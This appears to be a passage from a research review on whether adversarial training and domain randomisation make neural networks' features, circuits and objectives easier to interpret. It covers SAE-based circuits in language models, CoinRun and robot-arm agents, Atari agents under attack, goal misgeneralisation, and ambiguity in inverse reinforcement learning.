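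The robust model's advantage at high faithfulness held up in Elimadi's other checks. Six adversarially trained versions, with attacks of different sizes and weights, all needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness and either 1,000 or 2,000 to reach 90%, though two of the six failed a test of their robustness against a stronger attack. Elimadi also trained another pair of models on a different collection of web text. The robust model had 1,126 active entries and needed 2,000 edges to reach 95%, while the other model had 1,549 and needed 8,000. The robust model also had the smaller circuit at 70% here, so its earlier disadvantage at that level seems less reliable.

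Across the six versions, the number of active entries fell from about 1,480 with the weakest training to 1,180 with the strongest, while the size of the 95% circuit stayed the same. If circuits became smaller because there were fewer features, we would expect them to keep shrinking, although the coarse grid could hide a modest change.

Elimadi ran each circuit search once, on 200 prompts, and didn't measure how much circuit size varies when ordinary training is repeated. The two ordinary models, trained on different text, needed 16,000 and 8,000 edges to reach 95%, so some of the gap could be chance.

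A second task gave weaker evidence. The model had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with two digits above 41. The robust model had 360 active entries, and the other model had 563. Both first reached 90% faithfulness with 256 edges, but the robust model reached 95% with 2,000 edges, while the other needed 8,000. But the robust model also did worse on the task, scoring 0.44 against the other's 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. It may have needed fewer features and edges because it had learned less of the behaviour, so Elimadi doesn't treat this task as a fair test.

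### Why features and circuits can come apart

The SAE count covers one point in the network, while the circuit runs from the input to the output, so a computation with fewer features at that point can still have more edges to trace. Five features that each feed six later parts need 30 edges, while ten that each feed one part need ten.

How importance is spread across edges could explain why the ordinary model needs fewer edges than the robust one at low faithfulness but more at high faithfulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model has 10 strong edges that each contribute 8% of the score and 200 weak ones that each contribute 0.1%, while the robust model has 20 edges that each contribute 5%. To reach 70% of the score, the ordinary model needs 9 edges and the robust model needs 14. To reach 95%, the ordinary model needs 160 and the robust model needs 19.

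Adversarial training might produce this pattern by removing many weak contributions, much as it removed weak features in the toy networks of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. But the SAE results don't clearly support this. If the robust model had lost mainly weak features, it should need a larger share of its remaining features to account for 90% of the effect. The share was only slightly larger, at 23% in the robust model and 21% in the ordinary one.

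The method may also be more accurate for the robust model. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that attribution patching goes wrong mainly because the rest of the network responds non-linearly to a change, and adversarial training discourages abrupt responses to changes in the embeddings. If so, the robust model's important edges would rank higher, and its circuit would look smaller even if both models used the same number of edges. Averaging over blended prompts reduces this problem but may not remove it. Elimadi could check by patching every edge directly in both models, as Hanna and colleagues did for the original GPT-2 Small.

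### Do SAE entries cause behaviour?

The features being counted may not be the ones a model actually uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The type of SAE that Elimadi used explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the features, while another type found nearly all of them. On real language models, SAEs with partly random components did about as well as fully trained ones, even in a test of whether changing an entry edits the model's behaviour as intended (0.73 against 0.72). According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), SAEs can also get similar automatic scores for their feature descriptions on models with random weights and on trained models.

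An SAE can also have an entry that points in the right direction for a feature but stays inactive when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied a toy network with 22 known features. A well-trained SAE had a closely matching entry for each feature, but two of those entries never became active when their feature was present. In a poor SAE, this happened with 17 of the 22. Counting active entries would miss these features.

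These problems affect both of Elimadi's models, so they don't by themselves explain why one had fewer active entries. But they mean that 1,196 entries may not be 1,196 things the model uses. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that entries can meet all its criteria for good features without affecting behaviour, because later layers may not use them.

Elimadi tested for effects more directly by switching off each of the 100 most important entries and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. On the name task, the average change was smaller in the robust model for two of the three SAEs and larger for the third.

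### A larger model and a different behaviour

Few studies have compared the internals of ordinary and adversarially trained language models. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Adversarial training on the embeddings, which Elimadi also used, largely preserved the structure of this difference. When the model was instead trained against attacks on activations inside the network, two directions came to account for about 74% of the variation.

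The effect of adversarial training on a model's representations may therefore depend on where the attack acts and which behaviour researchers examine. Abbas and colleagues' comparison is less controlled than Elimadi's, because their ordinary model was the released version of Llama 2, which had no matching extra training. They also counted directions rather than looking for a circuit.

### Would a smaller circuit be easier to understand?

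Neither of Elimadi's circuits is small by human standards. Wang and colleagues explained 26 heads by studying what each group of heads did. Nobody has interpreted even the 1,000-edge circuits, which are only lists of connections. Elimadi didn't test whether people understood the robust model's circuit better. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit measures don't precisely capture human understanding.

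A circuit may also contain little that is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found circuits of heads and neuron layers for six tasks in five language models. With the method that Elimadi used, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Two methods also found largely different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of 0.23 (identical circuits would score 1). Circuits made of edges may be more specific, since Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Small shared few edges.

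Finding a circuit also requires knowing what behaviour to look for. Researchers have to choose a normal prompt, a corrupted prompt and a score that separates the two answers. That is easy for the name task, which has one right answer. For the mouse in the maze, a researcher would have to suspect that the mouse was heading for the corner before choosing mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Choosing between "Mary" and "John" is also a single grammatical step, which a model could carry out in the same way whatever its objective.

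## What does robustness training change inside reinforcement-learning agents?

A language model chooses between two names in one step, but an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it sees next. A few researchers have compared the insides of agents trained in varied surroundings or against attacks with those of ordinary agents. Training in varied surroundings seems to help people recognise what an agent detects. Training against attacks has less clear effects. In some Atari games, it seems to have moved an agent's weak points to other parts of the screen without removing them.

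### CoinRun agents and the number of levels

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can choose how many different ones an agent sees in training. In 2020, interpretability researchers varied this number to test whether training on more levels makes an agent's features easier to interpret.

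The agent saw one small image at a time and had no memory. Its network had five convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images. It output a policy and an estimate of the agent's chance of reaching the coin.

The team used Integrated Gradients, which Chalasani and colleagues had applied to pixels, to divide this estimate among the activations of the third convolutional layer. They then reduced the layer to a handful of features by grouping activations that tended to contribute together. They named each feature by looking at the parts of game images that activated it most. The named features helped them explain some of the agent's mistakes. In one frame, for example, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature.

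To check the names, the team edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the saw feature. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a saw, up from 0.37%, and did no worse with other hazards. The feature therefore detected saws, as its name suggested. But when the team made the saws invisible, the agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so it also had other ways of detecting saws, which a person who read only the named feature would have missed. Further edits could remove only about half of the agent's ability to avoid saws without damaging its other skills.

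The team then trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features from each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They checked whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. The table gives averages over both agents and both judges.

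| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. Those trained on 100 levels seem to have memorised them. In one such agent, the estimate rose smoothly during each level, as if it were tracking the time left, and the features focused on irrelevant background objects.

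Legibility took more training levels to improve than performance did. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the agents got better at new levels, but their features became no easier to interpret. With 3,000 training levels, the agents completed 90% of new levels, although only about a third of their features made sense to the judges. An agent can therefore perform well in new situations while most of its features remain hard to interpret.

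The scores were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. Without the higher score, the average for 100 levels would be 9%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the estimate rose more smoothly for agents trained on fewer. They stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which may have made it look stronger than it was. The team calls the results "primarily illustrative".

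### Readable where the training varied

The team proposed the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that people will usually be able to read an agent's features for one kind of thing, such as objects, if and only if that kind of thing varied enough in training. An agent that can memorise its training levels does not need to learn a general coin detector. The team is less confident in the "if" part, because a feature must also be relevant to the task, and considers the whole hypothesis "highly unproven".

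It fits what they found in the different layers. CoinRun randomises where objects appear, and only the third layer, which detects objects, was easy to read. The objects come from a small set of pictures, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised patches of colour that tell these pictures apart. The rules of the game never change, and the later layers combined objects in ways that the team couldn't decipher. The 84% figure therefore describes only the most readable layer. The architecture also helped, because using five convolutional layers instead of 12 concentrated the object detectors in one place.

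The team also tried to generate pictures from the agent's features, as researchers do with image classifiers. Beyond the first layer, they got only featureless clouds of colour. They retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, noisy images and, briefly, adversarial training, but noticed no difference.

This is surprising, because adversarial training makes such pictures much clearer in image classifiers. The team suspects that CoinRun requires little visual ability, since an agent can recognise a saw from a few pixels if nothing else in the game looks similar. If so, adversarial training might also do little to clarify generated pictures of a cheese detector in a simple maze.

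Some theory supports the idea that variety shapes what an agent represents. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. A causal model describes what affects what. For example, it could include the fact that touching a saw ends the game whatever the background looks like.

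The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices under many changes. In principle, a person could use this method to recover an agent's causal model without examining its network, and the paper demonstrates it on artificial data. However, the theorem doesn't show that the network stores the model in parts that a person would recognise.

### Robot arms and a red cube

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) varied the colours and textures an agent sees, whereas the CoinRun team varied the number of levels. They trained two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach for a red ball. All the agents saw the scene through a camera, and some also had sensors that measured the state of the arm's joints. For half the agents, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at random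 at every step.

The researchers then added a red cube, as wide as the ball, which none of the agents had seen in training. The table gives the success rates without and with the cube.

| Robot and inputs | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 100% → 77.5% | 98.3% → 91.3% |
| Fetch, camera and joint sensors | 100% → 24.3% | 99.7% → 96.3% |
| Jaco, camera only | 99.5% → 27.4% | 65.0% → 63.6% |
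| Jaco, camera and joint sensors | 99.5% → 25.8% | 99.1% → 97.0% |

Most of the ordinary agents seem to have learned to reach for anything large and red. A yellow ball, which also has a red component in a digital image, cut the success rate of the ordinary camera-only Jaco agents to 28.1%, while a blue ball cut it only to 72.0%. With randomised colours, the table or the arm could be red too, so colour alone no longer identified the target.

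Randomisation helped less with changes unlike those in training. In dimmer light, randomised Jaco agents with joint sensors succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 58.7% for those trained without randomisation. Moving the camera by 20 cm made every kind of agent perform much worse.

The randomised camera-only Jaco agents also did badly with the simulator's standard colours, succeeding only 65.0% of the time. They were almost perfect with random colours, so Dai and colleagues suggest that the agents had in some sense overfitted to the randomised scenes.

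To see what the agents relied on, the researchers covered small patches of the image and measured how much the network's output changed. They filled each patch with the matching part of an average image, because some agents mistook a blurred patch for the target. Ordinary Fetch agents responded to the yellow ball and the red cube, while randomised ones mostly ignored them. The researchers conclude that randomised agents without joint sensors use "a smaller set of more reliable visual cues".

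This is some of the most direct evidence that robustness training makes an agent rely on fewer features, but the researchers judged this from example images and didn't count the features.

The maps made from these patches could also mislead. The red cube reduced the success rate of both kinds of ordinary Jaco agent by more than 70 percentage points. The map for the camera-only agent clearly highlighted the cube, but the map for the agent with joint sensors barely did. Someone who saw only the second map might have concluded that the cube didn't matter.

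### Detectors, memory and "entangled" representations

The researchers had more success generating pictures from the arms' features than the CoinRun team had with its agent. In the second layer, many of the ordinary Fetch agents' filters produced patches of plain red. The randomised agents' filters produced pictures that looked more like the target itself, with red surrounded by blue-green. But some pictures were uninformative. One filter in a randomised Jaco agent produced an almost black image, as if it did nothing, but switching it off reduced the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%.

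Dai and colleagues expected randomised agents to have more redundant filters, so that losing one would matter less, but they found no sign of this. This is a little evidence against the idea that a robust agent would have several partly redundant ways to detect the same object.

The researchers also took trained networks and reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Randomised agents generally needed weights from later in training to work well. This mainly shows that they had more to learn. The researchers describe it as a need for more capacity to learn representations, but every agent had a network of the same size, and they found no sign that randomised agents needed more layers.

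The randomised agents relied more on memory than the ordinary agents did. Each network had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. When the researchers fixed this layer's state at its average value, the ordinary agents' success rates fell by 1 to 8 percentage points, while the randomised agents' fell by 16 to 33. This makes randomised agents harder to interpret in one respect, because their actions depend more on what they saw earlier, and understanding every feature of the current image might not explain why the arm moved as it did.

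A newer theoretical paper, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), gives one reason why variety in training and memory might occur together. The earlier theorem about causal models assumes that the agent is told which environment it is in. An agent that has only its own past observations must store in memory anything it learns about its current environment. This may not explain the robot arms, which could see most of what had changed in a single image.

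Dai and colleagues also found that randomised agents had more "entangled" representations. In interpretability research, this word often means that a network mixes several concepts together, which would be bad for legibility. Here it means that the network's activations are similar under different test conditions, such as normal and dim light. The score is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\log\frac{\sum_{b\ne n} c_{nb}}{\sum_{b\ne n,\;y_b=y_n} c_{nb}},$$

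where $B$ is the number of recorded activations, $c_{nb}$ is a measure of how close activations $n$ and $b$ are, and $y$ is the test condition in which each occurred. The top of the fraction adds up an activation's closeness to all the others, and the bottom includes only those from the same condition. If activations from different conditions are far apart, the two sums are almost equal and the score is close to 0. If half of the total closeness comes from other conditions, the fraction is 2 and the score is 0.69.

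In the Jaco agents with joint sensors, randomisation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.65 in the first layer and from 0.66 to 1.37 in the recurrent layer. The rise in the recurrent layer means the share of closeness from the same condition fell from about a half to about a quarter. The researchers calculated these scores after reducing the activations to two dimensions, which can distort distances, but the score rose in every layer of all four set-ups.

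This kind of entanglement could help legibility, since a ball detector is easier to describe if it responds the same way under any lighting. The score doesn't measure whether a single unit also responds to the table or the gripper.

### Atari agents trained against attacks

Domain randomisation makes large, random changes to a scene. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained to withstand small, worst-case changes to the image in four Atari games. These agents estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Their training adds a penalty based on how far a permitted change to the image could raise another action's estimate above that of the chosen one. Researchers call this training "certified" because it uses mathematical bounds on the effect of any permitted change.

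Korkmaz's method finds the pattern of pixels to which an agent is most sensitive over a whole game:

1. For each image $i$, compute the gradient $g_i$. This is the change in pixels that most quickly makes the agent less likely to take its chosen action.
2. Collect the gradients from $n$ images over ten games.
3. Find the pattern $z$, with length 1, that makes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z\cdot g_i)^2$ as large as possible.

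For example, suppose the screen has two pixels and the gradients for three images are $(3, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The average squared gradient is 4.33 along a pattern with only the first pixel and 0.33 along one with only the second. The first pixel is therefore the main weak point, even though the first two gradients point in opposite directions. In a real game, the pattern has a value for every pixel, so Korkmaz can display it as an image.

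The pattern for an ordinary agent playing the tennis-like game Pong highlighted the area where the agent's paddle moves. In all four games, the patterns for adversarially trained agents were more concentrated than those for ordinary agents and covered different parts of the screen. Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained agents still have non-robust features, but different ones from ordinary agents.

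Korkmaz also measured the size of the gradient from image to image. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it varied much more for the adversarially trained agents, with large jumps at some moments. Someone who examined a few typical moments might therefore miss the ones when the agent was most fragile.

The method always finds a pattern of length 1 unless every gradient is zero, so a pattern alone doesn't show that an agent is easy to fool. Patterns can also vary between sets of games played by the same agent. On Korkmaz's scale from 0 to 1, the patterns from two sets of games by the same ordinary agent had an overlap of 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong. Some of the difference between ordinary and robust agents could come from this variation.

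The earlier paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) shows more directly that adversarially trained agents were still vulnerable. Korkmaz took a single image from a game played by an ordinary agent, computed a small change that would alter that agent's action, and added the same change to every image that an adversarially trained agent saw. The table gives the damage as a share of the gap between the agent's normal score and the score from always choosing the worst action.

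| Game | Random noise | Change computed in the same game | Change computed in another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
| Pong | 1.9% | 100% | 65.9% |
| BankHeist | 6.1% | 75.8% | 24.1% |

The robust agents were therefore sensitive to some of the same patterns as ordinary agents, even when the pattern came from another game. This seems to conflict with the later finding that robust and ordinary agents have weak points in different places. Both findings could be true if robust agents respond most to new patterns but keep some sensitivity to the old ones. Korkmaz also chose the size of the changes so that random noise would be harmless, rather than to match the limit used in training, so the agents may have faced changes they hadn't been trained to resist.

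Some of these patterns had a consistent effect on ordinary agents. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that changed became the same action. In JamesBond, one fixed pattern did far more damage than a new one computed for each image (61% against 10%), because it kept pushing the agent towards an action that stopped it from jumping far enough. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that the agents use such patterns to choose actions. A person might therefore learn what a feature does even if it looks like noise.

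The concentrated patterns in robust agents resemble the sparse gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that when an attacker can change each pixel by a limited amount, adversarial training acts as a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This penalty extends the one on a linear classifier's weights to networks and favours gradients that are zero for most pixels. If the same applies to agents, the training would produce concentrated patterns whether or not the pixels with nonzero gradients mean anything to a person.

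Attacks can also change which parts of an image an agent relies on. In *ARB4WM* (2026), agents that learn to predict their surroundings controlled a simulated arm reaching for a target. Attacks that barely changed the image could change which regions affected the arm's movement, and some agents came to depend on broad areas instead of the target. Cresswell notes that small alterations can change an explanation without changing the model's answer. A map of influential image regions made under normal conditions may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent does under attack.

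### Policies that use few bits

In these studies, robustness was the aim and any change in the number of features was a side effect. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) instead limited how much information an agent could take from its surroundings and then tested whether it became more robust.

Their agent has three parts. An encoder turns each observation $s_t$ into a short description $z_t$, a policy chooses an action $a_t$ from that description, and a model predicts the next description. Training replaces the reward $r$ with

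$$r + \lambda\big(\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the probability that the encoder gives to the new description after seeing the observation, $m$ is the probability that the model gave it beforehand, and $\lambda$ is the price of information. If the model gave the description a probability of 1/8 and the encoder gives it 1/2, the observation has supplied $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and the agent pays for both. If the model had already predicted 1/2, the agent pays nothing.

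The agent can save bits by ignoring irrelevant details, predicting better, or avoiding situations that are hard to predict. In a simulated running task where descriptions had 50 coordinates, an unrestricted policy used all 50, a policy limited to 10 bits per observation used 10, and one limited to 0.3 bits used two.

The restricted policies were also more robust. They did better when observations were missing, when an attacker altered their observations or pushed them off course, and when the robot became heavier or the ground more slippery. In one test, attacks made a four-legged robot flip over when its policy used three or more bits, but not when it used fewer. The main disadvantage was a lower reward in training.

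This shows that a policy can be robust and have few features, but the limit on information caused both, so the result doesn't show that robustness training would have produced the same short descriptions. Eysenbach and colleagues also didn't test whether people could tell what the two remaining coordinates meant. Each could combine many joint angles and speeds.

The restricted policies behaved more predictably. In a driving simulation, they overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front, because driving close to other cars requires detailed information about where they are. An observer could easily predict this behaviour but might mistake it for a desire to be safe, when the policies kept their distance to use less information.

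*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) made agents attend to only a few parts of each image. In most of the video games it tested, these agents did better on new levels than agents that could attend to everything. In CoinRun and two other games, they did at least as well, but sparsity seemed to have no real benefit.

### Reading a humanoid robot's weights

Features are easier to name when the inputs already have names. In *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that control the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The inputs include the position and speed of each of the robot's 29 joints. For each joint, they averaged the absolute values of its first-layer weights over all 128 units and 50 training runs.

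The waist and hips had the largest weights, followed by the rest of the legs and then the arms. The pattern was much the same whether the robot had learned to walk, dance or do a spinning kick. It also appeared in a walking network trained to imitate another network. The researchers call this pattern a "kinematic prior", meaning it reflects how the robot's body moves.

In one comparison, networks trained with and without domain randomisation from the same starting weights ended up with substantially and systematically different weights, but their overall structure was similar. Domain randomisation therefore doesn't seem necessary for this kind of legibility.

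The pattern shows which joints matter most but not what the robot is trying to do, because networks for walking and for kicking show similar patterns. Weight size is also only a rough guide to importance, because later layers may amplify a small signal or suppress a large one.

### Variety and attacks as routes to readable features

Random variation and worst-case attacks remove different kinds of feature. In the linear classifier with 100 weak features, training against an attacker who could change each feature by 0.2 reduced the weak features' weights to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would raise each feature's variance from 1 to 1.04. The best weight is proportional to the signal divided by the variance, so each weight would fall by about 4%. To reduce the weights by 99%, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 10.

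Small random changes do little, which fits Feather and colleagues' finding that random alterations didn't make metamers easier to recognise. Domain randomisation works because its changes are large. If the table can be any colour, its colour is almost useless as a cue. But a faint pattern that the designer didn't think to vary may remain a usable cue. An attacker searches for such patterns automatically, but it can make only small changes to each image, so it can't change the table from brown to blue.

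There is currently better evidence that varied training levels produce readable features than that adversarial training does. In CoinRun, people judged the features, and the improvement was large despite the problems with the scoring. In the tests of adversarially trained Atari agents, nobody judged individual features, and the CoinRun team tried adversarial training only briefly. A fair comparison would train agents on the same game with more levels, with attacks, with both and with neither, then ask people to predict what each feature responds to without telling them how the agent was trained.

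Even training with a great deal of variety can leave fragile features in place. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) studied simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by playing against many older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while a new one trained specifically to beat this runner won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over or failed to reach the line.

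The researchers found the cause by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the new blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse against a normal one, losing 78% of its games. The blocker's position was therefore a useful feature that an opponent could exploit, much like the non-robust features in photographs. The position has an obvious meaning, so the runner was fragile because of how it used the information. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time.

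Gleave and colleagues also retrained runners against the new blocker. This protected them from that blocker, but the same method then found another that could beat them, this time by physically getting in the way. Training with both variety and attacks might remove more fragile features than either does alone, but only if it covers the right changes. For example, if the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, neither new layouts nor small changes to the pixels would discourage an agent from ignoring it.

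## Do readable features reveal what an agent is pursuing?

An agent can have a readable feature for an object without pursuing that object. The CoinRun agent that an interpretability team studied in 2020 had a readable feature for coins, but when other researchers ran the same agent on levels where the coin was not at the end, it still ran to the end and got the coin only if it bumped into it on the way.

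### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The number of coins an agent collects can be misleading about whether it seeks them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

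When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. Changing the behaviour of the mouse in the maze took more randomisation. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at random in increasingly large regions around the upper right corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

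A surprisingly low share of randomly placed coins, 2%, was enough to change what the agents learned. Armstrong and colleagues' simple program, which only goes right, missed 44.5% of randomly placed coins. An agent with that miss rate would lose less than 1% of its total reward when 2% of the coins are placed randomly, so someone who checked only the overall success rate in training might not notice the difference between 99% and 100%.

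### Why no feature shows "go right"

Features and maps of influential pixels describe how a network's output depends on what it sees. They may not reveal a rule about actions, such as "go right", because an agent can follow it while hardly looking at the screen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's score for moving right is $3 - 5s$, where $s$ is 1 if there is a saw directly ahead and 0 otherwise, and that the agent moves right whenever the score is positive. Integrated Gradients produces a map of which parts of the image account for the difference between this score and the score for a baseline image, such as a blank screen. With a saw ahead, the difference is −5, and all of it is attributed to the saw. On a clear stretch, the difference is 0, so the map is empty even though the agent is moving right. The agent moves right because of the 3, which cancels out because it is part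 of both scores. A person could read the map correctly and learn that the agent avoids saws without learning where it is going.

In a real network, many weights might together play the role of the 3. Someone who traced the whole circuit for moving right might find those weights, but they would not appear in a list of features.

It also matters which output people try to explain. Agents like these have a policy, or "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The 2020 study explained the critic's estimate. Langosco and colleagues compared their critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

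The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so we would expect the agent to be heading for the wall. The researchers tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it carried on to the right all 114 times it got there. Even a perfect understanding of the critic would have led us to predict the wrong behaviour, because the actor and the critic had learned different objectives, neither of which was the coin.

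Moving the coin also affected the features. When the researchers repeated the 2020 analysis on levels with moved coins, no feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. Several instead combined coins with saws or coloured ground. This fits the diversity hypothesis, since the coin's position had never varied in training.

### When features do help

Features are more informative when the possible objectives depend on different things in the image. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. If someone had looked inside the network beforehand and found a detector for yellow but none for diagonal lines, they could have predicted that the mouse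 would prefer the gem.

If the line had changed colour at random during training, the mouse would have had to use the shape instead.

In the researchers' last game, a harder case, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

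An agent needs to detect both keys and chests whether it collects keys for their own sake or only to open chests. A complete list of its features would therefore be the same for both objectives. To tell them apart, a person would have to find out how the network responds to another key when the agent already has enough to open the chests.

### Telling two objectives apart

An observer can use Bayes' rule to compare two possible goals, "reach the coin" and "go right". Suppose both seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that a coin-seeking agent would get 95% of moved coins (an invented figure) and a right-going agent would get 55.5%. The odds stay at 1 to 1 while the coin is at the far right.

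Once the coin moves, a single miss makes "go right" $0.445/0.05 = 8.9$ times as likely as "reach the coin". A single success makes "reach the coin" only $0.95/0.555 \approx 1.7$ times as likely as "go right", because a right-going agent often gets the coin by accident, but ten successes in a row would raise the odds to more than 200 to 1. A more efficient test would put the coin where a right-going agent would never touch it, such as to the left of the starting point.

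Moving the coin during training therefore changes which objective the agent is likely to learn and makes that objective easier to infer. If an agent reliably gets randomly placed coins, an observer can rule out "go right" without looking inside the network. Moving the coin only in tests also makes the objective easier to infer, but it doesn't change which objective the agent is likely to learn.

A test like this is informative only if the agent stays competent. Langosco and colleagues made this point precisely by comparing how well two kinds of explanation account for an agent's path $\tau$. The goal-directed explanation has the probability

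$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $R$ is a possible goal and $\eta(R)$ is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. The other explanation is the same kind of sum over simple rules that choose an action from what is directly in front of the agent. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares, an agent that kept going to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised one route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 6.7%.

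The first agent's mistake shows where it is heading, but the second agent's random movements reveal no goal. This is one way robustness training could make objectives more legible without changing any features, because an agent that copes with many environments can be tested in more of them, and its behaviour there will more often reveal what it is pursuing.

The observer also needs a list of possible objectives. Armstrong and colleagues used a company's proprietary algorithm to produce one. It compared images from the original training with images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without reward information for the new levels. It produced two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose the correct function by looking at a high-scoring image for each. An agent trained on the chosen reward got 71.70% of the moved coins,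 and one trained on the average of the two got 65.42%.

This method finds an ambiguity in the training data and presents it as a single choice for a person to make, rather than reading an existing agent's objective. It is easier to apply in CoinRun, which has two obvious candidate objectives, than in a task with hundreds.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The coin and the right-hand end are an example of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that would make a given policy optimal. For an environment with a finite number of states, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as

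$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

$R$ lists the reward in each state. The table $P_a$ lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the same table for the agent's own choices. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total future reward from each state, so the formula requires the agent's choice to lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative.

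Take a corridor with three squares, where the agent always moves right and then stays at the right-hand end. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the rewards are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ from left to right, the condition becomes

$$r_3 \ge r_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\,r_3 + 0.1\,r_2 \ge r_1.$$

The rewards $(0, 0, 1)$ satisfy this, but so do $(0, 0.9, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0, 1)$. Even $(0, 0, 0)$ does, because all actions are equally good when every reward is zero.

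If a wall separated the middle and right-hand squares, the agent would stay in the middle with rewards of $(0, 0.9, 1)$ and go to the left with rewards of $(0.8, 0, 1)$. Watching the agent in this second environment can therefore distinguish two explanations that no amount of watching in the first could.

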